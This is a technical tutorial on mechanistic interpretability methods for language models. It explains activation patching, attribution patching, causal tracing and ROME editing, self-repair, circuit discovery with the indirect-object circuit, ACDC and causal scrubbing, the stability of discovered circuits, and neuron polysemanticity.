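### Three runs on the price task

Suppose a researcher wants to find where Alpaca represents what it has computed about the price. Two prompts have the same bounds, 1.30 and 8.55, and differ only in the amount. The source input has 3.50, for which the answer is "Yes", and the base input has 9.50, for which it is "No". The researcher runs Alpaca on the source input and stores its activations, then runs it normally on the base input. In a third run, the researcher uses the base input again but replaces the activation at one layer and token position with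 the one stored from the source input before the rest of the network runs. If the output moves towards "Yes", the stored activation contains something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No})$, which researchers normalise so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch reproduced the source run's answer in full:

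$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{source}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 on the source input, −3 on the base input and −1.25 after the patch, the score is 1.75/7, or 0.25. Alpaca still answers "No", so a researcher who only counted changed answers would miss the effect.

One patch tests one place, so researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position, and average over many pairs of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, still describes this procedure. Some results are inevitable, since before the first layer only the patch at the amount can matter, because the prompts are identical everywhere else, and after the last layer only the final position matters, because the logits come from there. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda traced how the effect moves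 between layers in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The effect stayed at the second "John" until layers 7 and 8 and then moved to the final token. Nanda points out that this shows where the information about which name came second is, but not what the model computes from it.

The choice of prompts determines which parts patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that deal with the language. Parts that do the same thing on both prompts don't show up. In the price experiment, these would include whatever makes Alpaca answer in one word.

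### Logits, probabilities and loss

Probability is more intuitive than logit difference, but how much a patch changes it depends heavily on the starting point. If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, the patch above raises the probability of "Yes" from 4.7 to 22.3 percent. The same increase of 1.75 in the logit difference, starting from 4, would raise it from 98.2 to 99.7 percent. The loss on the correct token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, also changes little once that probability is close to 1. Neither probability nor loss distinguishes a component that favours "Yes" over "No" from one that raises both at the expense of every other word.

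Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored individual heads in GPT-2 Small after changing the second name in sentences like Nanda's. The original answer then had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One head that earlier work had found to be harmful scored −0.022, which was within the normal variation between heads, but Zhang and Nanda detected it using the logit difference.

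Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason, but it can also be misleading. A patch that only damages the model pushes it towards guessing, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so increases the difference, as if the patch had helped restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest KL divergence, which measures how much the whole output distribution has changed, for cases where no single pair of answers captures the behaviour.

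### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The price experiment could also patch activations from the "No" prompt into the "Yes" prompt. When one run is correct and the other corrupted, researchers call patching from the correct run into the corrupted one "denoising" and the reverse "noising", even when no noise is added. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

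Denoising, which restores components, and noising, which breaks them, can give very different results. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply the right input. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. Breaking either one spoils the answer, so noising finds all three. If C needs only one of the two inputs, the results reverse, because restoring either one is enough and breaking one does nothing while the other still works. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment may therefore miss most of the components involved.

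A successful restoration is also easy to overinterpret. A late activation from the correct run already contains the results of earlier computation, so patching it in can restore the answer even if the component that produced it computed little of that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the restored components as a cross-section of the circuit, through which the relevant information passes, and not necessarily the whole circuit.

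### Zeros, averages and added noise

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the simplest version sets its output to zero. However, zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset is somewhat better. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on another prompt, which is a value the component does produce. The measured effect varies with the prompt chosen, so researchers average it over several prompts. When the other prompt differs from the original in one chosen respect, resample ablation is the same operation as noising.

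Researchers also choose how to corrupt the prompt. They can add random noise to the embeddings of the important words or swap those words for similar ones, as in replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Noise works on any prompt, while a swap needs a replacement with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods often identify different components as important. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times as high after noise as after a swap.

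Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's normal operation as well as removing information. On intact sentences, the GPT-2 Small heads that copy a name to the output put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. After a swap, they attend to the other name in the same way, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where these heads attend brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever possible. They don't dismiss every result from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak.

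### Direct effects and particular paths

An ordinary patch measures a total effect, since the change can reach the output by any route. The direct effect counts only what the component itself adds to the final sum, with every other component held at its original value. For a head at the last position whose output changes from $a$ to $\tilde a$, and with the rescaling $s$ also held fixed, it is

$$\text{direct effect} = W_U\big(s \odot (\tilde a - a)\big)$$

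The direct effect of patching a head is the change in that head's term in the sum that makes up the logits. A head at an earlier position has no direct effect on the answer, because its information has to pass through another head to reach the last position. It may still have a large total effect.

Path patching isolates the effect of one route through the model. To test whether head A affects the answer through a later head B, a researcher runs the base input with A's output taken from the source input and all other heads frozen at their base values, and records what B would compute. The researcher then runs the base input again with only B's output changed to the recorded value. Any change in the answer must have come from A through B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced this version for GPT-2 Small. It does not freeze the MLP layers, so a path from A through an MLP layer to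 B also counts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised the technique to any set of paths.

This can distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. A might affect the output only through B, or it might have a direct path to the output while B reads A's result and strengthens or weakens it.

### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Patching all 1,024 heads in Alpaca separately at each position of a 60-token prompt takes 61,440 runs for one pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the chosen measure $M$, meaning how fast it changes with each number in each activation. The estimated effect of a patch is this gradient multiplied by the size of the change:

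$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

Nanda calculated that the estimate takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. It assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly, which is reasonable for one head's output but poor for the whole residual stream, where $\delta$ is large. Nanda presented it as a way to find candidates for proper patching. False negatives are the worst errors for that purpose, because the components it misses don't get tested.

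*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of false negatives. First, when a head's attention is almost entirely on one token, the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could move the attention elsewhere. Second, positive and negative effects can cancel. The paper addresses the first by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by dropping parts of the backward pass at random so that the effects no longer cancel.

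Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curved response of the network after the patched component. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. One more backward pass gives the term without computing the whole matrix. For large changes, they divide the patch into steps and correct each one. These are their errors on Llama 3.1 8B for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

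| Task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Choosing a greater number | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Completing a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well on the first two tasks but hardly at all on facts, where gradient estimates remain a poor substitute for patching. The size of the added term relative to the original estimate also helps identify unreliable estimates. In GPT-2 Small, it flagged a head that ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. On the name task, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation.

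The same approximation can score the connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used these scores to remove unimportant connections. On average, this recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods that patched each connection in turn.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's embeddings, and restored one activation at a time from a run without the noise.

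Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues had expected a strong effect at the end of the prompt, but not one so early in the sentence. MLP layers seemed to be responsible for this early effect. Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP layers at that token at their corrupted values, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped.

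"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt. To test this, the paper introduced ROME, which changes a fact by editing one MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which a key vector $k_*$ for the subject retrieves a value vector. It finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, then makes the smallest suitable change to $W$ so that $Wk_* = v_*$. On a standard set of question-answering edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

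The location is less precise than it may appear. For the MLP results, Meng and colleagues restored several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda repeated this with windows of three, five and ten layers and found peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, so the peak should be attributed to the whole window. The peak was weak when they restored single layers, and the clear peak around layer 16 disappeared when they corrupted the prompt by swapping words instead of adding noise.

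### Where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing was a poor guide to where individual facts could be edited, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where the model stores them. The paper used 652 facts that GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers outside 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, but edits inside that range still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers.

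The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. There was little variation left for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, where the layer explained less, and with tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance. It helped most when the editing task also used a noised subject, as tracing does, but even then, editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing result worked better.

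The finding undermines the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it. It also makes a successful edit weak evidence for a tracing result, because an edit elsewhere would probably have succeeded too. It does not refute tracing as a method for finding which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues also found that, on average, ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, which remains useful for editing.

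### Self-repair

A component may matter a great deal when a model runs normally and still have little effect when a researcher removes it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect on the top answer in the intact model, then replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured the total effect. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost the removed layer's input, which should, if anything, have increased the damage.

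Later layers had made up for the loss. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

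Suppose one layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and later layers restore 70 percent of that when that layer is removed. Removing it then lowers the logit by only 0.6, the same as removing a layer that adds 0.6 and has no backup. Ranking components by ablation therefore undervalues those with good backups. Comparing direct and total effects can reveal this, and so can removing a component together with its suspected replacements. Denoising also helps, because either the component or its backup is enough on its own.

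Earlier researchers had attributed models' ability to survive such damage to dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They speculate that training occasionally breaks components by itself, which would favour networks that can cope.

Layers also partly cancel one another's output when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tends to point partly against that of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). Instruction-tuned versions show the same pattern. A layer's direct effect may therefore overstate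 how much of its output survives to the end. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so lessons from the many patching studies on that model may not apply to newer ones.

### Chat templates and long answers

Most of these experiments use short prompts that end just before a one-word answer. A chat model receives the user's words inside a template that marks where each turn begins and ends, so it predicts the first word of its reply at a marker or line break. Information about the question may collect there. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers correct each other most often on line breaks, punctuation and numbers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore patches the question and the "filler" tokens in the model's response, such as line breaks and indentation, first separately and then together.

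Patching by position also requires the tokens in the two prompts to line up. They do in the price task because every amount takes up the same number of tokens, but ordinary requests rarely match this way. If one prompt is a word longer than the other, a patch at the same numbered position inserts the activation for a different word.

Activation patching is also harder to apply to long answers, because there is no obvious pair of logits to compare. The first word may be "Sure" whether or not the advice that follows is good. If the model generates freely after a patch, its text may soon differ from the original, and from then on its activations reflect the new text as well as the patch. A researcher can avoid this by fixing two complete answers in advance and measuring how the patch changes the probability of each, but the result then applies only to those two wordings.

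The effect of patching is easier to measure in a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for reward models, patches activations between a preferred answer and a rejected one and measures how much of the difference in score disappears. When the answers have different lengths, it copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. This makes patching possible, but activations at the same position may be largely unrelated after the answers diverge.

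Another approach avoids having to match different prompts by running the same prompt through two models. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes activations from a specialised model and inserts them into the model it was trained from. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in the activations must come from the additional training. This can locate where the new behaviour takes effect during a run, but the weights that produce it may be in earlier layers. The paper therefore also transfers weights between the models to look for those that produce the behaviour.

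## Circuit analysis: from important parts to a working account

Once patching has identified the components that affect an answer, researchers can ask what each one reads, what it adds to the residual stream and which later components use the result. In circuit analysis, they look for a subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task, and try to work out how these parts together produce the answer. Researchers developed the method on models far smaller than Alpaca.

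### The procedure

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that several earlier studies had followed. Researchers choose a narrow task, because a vague behaviour probably mixes several circuits. They write prompts that elicit the behaviour and matching prompts that lack the crucial information, and they pick a measure such as the logit difference. They also divide the model into units, usually attention heads and MLP layers, sometimes with a separate unit for each token position. These units form a graph, with a connection, or edge, from each unit to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream.

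The search usually starts at the logits. Activation patching identifies the components that affect the answer directly, then the components that affect those, and so on back towards the input. Researchers propose a role for each component based on where it attends and what it writes, then test it experimentally. Finally, they remove everything outside the circuit and measure how well the circuit alone performs the task.

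### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research studied incomplete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 Small assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3 percent of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm could solve this task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. For patching, Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

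They found 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Write the position of the earlier "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Supply the same position by another route |
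| S-inhibition heads (4) | Last token | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers (3) | Last token | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers (2) | Last token | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers (8) | Last token | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. They used path patching from each head to the logits to identify the name movers, which attend mainly to the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five most promoted tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers then patched into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition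 heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated or where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with altered position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. So the early heads mostly pass on a position in the sentence rather than the name "John", which a list of important heads would not have revealed.

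Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. This was an early observation of the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues later measured in Chinchilla. The negative name movers are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty for its mistakes. The account also covers very little about MLP layers. Removing any one of them after the first does little harm, but GPT-2 Small can't do the task when all of these later layers are removed together.

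### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ outputs its average value over the three-name sentences. Averaging keeps the grammatical information but removes information about which name repeats.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

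A faithful circuit can still leave out half the explanation. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after losing the same components. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this quantity should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

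In the example, if $K$ is the circuit that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of $C$, but the model still answers correctly through the other circuit. The 26 heads here have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues found only small differences when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then built subsets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the strict definition.

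Minimality requires every component to be needed for something. For each component $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the others for which this quantity is large:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The definition includes $K$ because components can be redundant, so a name mover may seem unimportant until its backups are removed. Every component passed, but the lowest score was about 1 percent of the original logit difference, so some of the heads contribute very little.

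Faithfulness by itself is a poor guide. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but tests on random subsets were enough to show that it was much less complete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer John 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, while an extra mention of John lowered the rate to 0.4 percent. This is good evidence for the general account, though they admit that someone could have found such examples without it.

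### Automated circuit discovery

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual patching. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies the graph $G$, the prompts, their corrupted counterparts and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Start with a copy $H$ of the full graph, with its components in order from the output back to the input.
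2. Take the next component and consider each edge that leads into it.
3. Temporarily remove the edge $e$ by replacing the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how far the output distribution is from the full model's, and delete the edge permanently if the distance has grown by less than the threshold:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

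5. Otherwise restore the edge, and continue until every component has had its turn.

With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would delete an edge whose removal raises the distance from 0.200 to 0.204 and keep one whose removal raises it to 0.230. ACDC compares each removal with the current graph, not the original, so many small losses can add up. The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests edges. If two edges do the same job, it may delete whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

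Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. In one of these tasks, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

Other results depended heavily on ACDC's settings. ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as its measure, since removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the exact circuits when it replaced them with zeros, although zeros are usually the worse choice. The manually identified circuits used to judge ACDC are also imperfect.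 The circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect that it includes some unnecessary edges and omits others that belong.

ACDC also takes a lot of computation because it tests each edge separately, and Alpaca has about 1.6 million edges by the same count. Most newer methods therefore estimate the effects from gradients, as in the edge version of attribution patching that Syed and colleagues tested. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original. It does well on benchmarks, but ACDC can still outperform it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open models. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits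 of the same size kept 2 to 15 percent.

### Causal scrubbing

ACDC returns a graph without explaining what its parts do, and a circuit can be faithful even if the researcher has misunderstood every head in it. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing to test the explanation too. The researcher writes down which property of the input each component represents. The test then replaces each component's output with its output on another prompt that has the same value of that property. For components the researcher considers irrelevant, the replacement comes from a prompt chosen at random. The test is recursive, so each replacement output is computed from inputs that have been through the same process. If the hypothesis is right, these changes randomise only what doesn't matter, and the model should perform as before.

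Suppose someone claims that a head in Alpaca represents only whether the price exceeds the lower bound. On a prompt with a price of 3.50 and a lower bound of 1.30, the test could replace the head's output with its output from a prompt with a price of 6.20 and a lower bound of 2.00, because both prices are above their lower bounds. If later layers also use the exact price from this head, the swap will give them the wrong price and Alpaca will make more mistakes.

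Researchers usually report the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the outputs have no relation to the right answers. If $L_{\text{random}}$ is 2.5, the intact model's loss is 0.5, and the scrubbed model's loss is 1.0, then the hypothesis recovers 75 percent. A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. For example, if the hypothesis is that every component represents the entire prompt, the test has nothing to swap, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

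### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small's 117 million. They used the pretrained model without instruction tuning, so the study tested the effect of size but not of instruction tuning. Each prompt opened by stating that an intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions and ended with "Answer: (", which made a letter the natural next token.

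The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on the letter of the right answer and, separately, on its text.

| Parameters | Accuracy on the letter | Accuracy on the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

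The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to letters. It also failed on made-up questions that asked only which option was identical to a given word. The largest model did well on these, so studying this ability required using it. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a neural network.

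Lieberum and colleagues began by measuring each component's direct effect on the logits, over 128 prompts from six subjects in which Chinchilla does well. They calculated this effect as the component's contribution to the right letter's logit minus its average contribution to the logits of all four letters. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, and just 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together from a prompt with a different right answer transferred most of the model's performance to the new answer. They describe this check as a simplified form of causal scrubbing.

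The most interesting of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and raise its logit. Of the other heads, some always attend to one particular letter, some spread their attention over all four, and some seem to amplify information already at the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues also traced the circuit one step further back, to "content gatherers". These heads attend to the text of the correct option and bring information to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. One content gatherer has little direct effect on the logits but a very large total effect.

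They then tried to work out what the correct letter heads represent. For each head, they collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four letters, subtracted the averages, and found the directions along which the vectors varied most. Three directions captured 65 to 80 percent of the variation, and restricting the heads to these three dimensions did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed a tetrahedron. Three is the smallest number of dimensions in which four points can all be equally far apart. Each query pointed towards the key for the right answer.

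The heads seem to use a general feature for position in a list together with something specific to the labels A, B, C and D. If each position in this space meant only "first item in the list", "second item" and so on, the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation between options or deleting the opening sentence made no significant difference, but when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the usual letters with random capitals, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The new queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. Results with the labels 1 to 4 didn't help settle the question, because Chinchilla itself did badly with them.

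Other results remain unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. The study also did not cover how Chinchilla determines which option is correct, which is the harder part of answering a question.

Locating the important parts scaled to a large model much better than explaining them did. A few runs measure the direct effects of all 5,200 components, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the model. Explaining one class of heads took a hypothesis, a set of altered prompts and a good deal of judgement, and the explanation was still only partly right. Lieberum and colleagues tried to describe the correct letter heads in a few lines of code, but found that names such as "item number" suggest a cleaner concept than the one the heads use.

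### Would another researcher find the same circuit?

Automated methods make it easy to run the same search many times, and since 2025 several groups have checked how much the results vary. They usually measure the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

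Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 Small and on the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The circuits they found had an average overlap of 0.56 when they repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts, and about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased them. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, but instruction tuning did not significantly affect the variation. ACDC was also less consistent on larger models. Makou and colleagues found that the average overlap between repeated runs fell from 0.80 on Pythia 70M to 0.39 on Pythia 1.4B.

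Some of the circuits in these comparisons rarely match the full model's answers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard varied the scoring method and other settings for the instruction-tuned Llama. On the indirect-object task, the resulting circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave different answers from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. It's not very surprising that such poor circuits disagree with one another.

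The circuit found for a task can also depend on the prompt's wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences in a subject-verb agreement task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. A search that averages over many templates may therefore combine several circuits into one that the model never uses as a whole. This would be a serious problem for instruction-tuned models, since users can phrase the same request in many ways.

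Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a task in which Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words in some runs and rarer ones in others. Edges that appeared only with rare words improved performance on common words nearly as much as on rare ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the conditions gave at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time. They also warn against the common practice of testing a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components intact, including those the search rejected, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

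Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The study combined different search methods, types of ablation, measures, thresholds and prompts from published work, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04, and their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. The most common result, found in 41 percent of the circuits, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common, found in 28 percent, to late layers.

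The 0.04 figure exaggerates the problem because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have an overlap above 0.01 with one of 1,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most, only somewhat better than the 38 percent for random circuits. Mahale and Makou and colleagues may disagree about whether different circuits do the same job because they compared different sets of circuits. Makou and colleagues kept the method and threshold fixed for each model and used circuits that mostly retained its accuracy, whereas a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges.

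Researchers can make the results more consistent by repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select, as Makou and colleagues recommend. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between runs with different random seeds. But even when a circuit is found consistently, other circuits may also be correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

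## Features found without labels

Attention heads and MLP layers are convenient units for a circuit, but each does many unrelated jobs on different kinds of text. An MLP layer in Alpaca contains 11,008 neurons, so knowing that the layer matters for the price task reveals very little about what happens inside it. The natural next step is to look at single neurons, but most of them are hard to describe.

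### Why neurons mix unrelated things

One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features outnumber the neurons and have to share them.

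Bricken and colleagues also show how training can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. In their example, a network has a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, and a different token follows each. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly in that context and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network splits its probability between two tokens in every context, and the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues gave up trying to make each neuron mean one thing by training models with very few neurons active at once.

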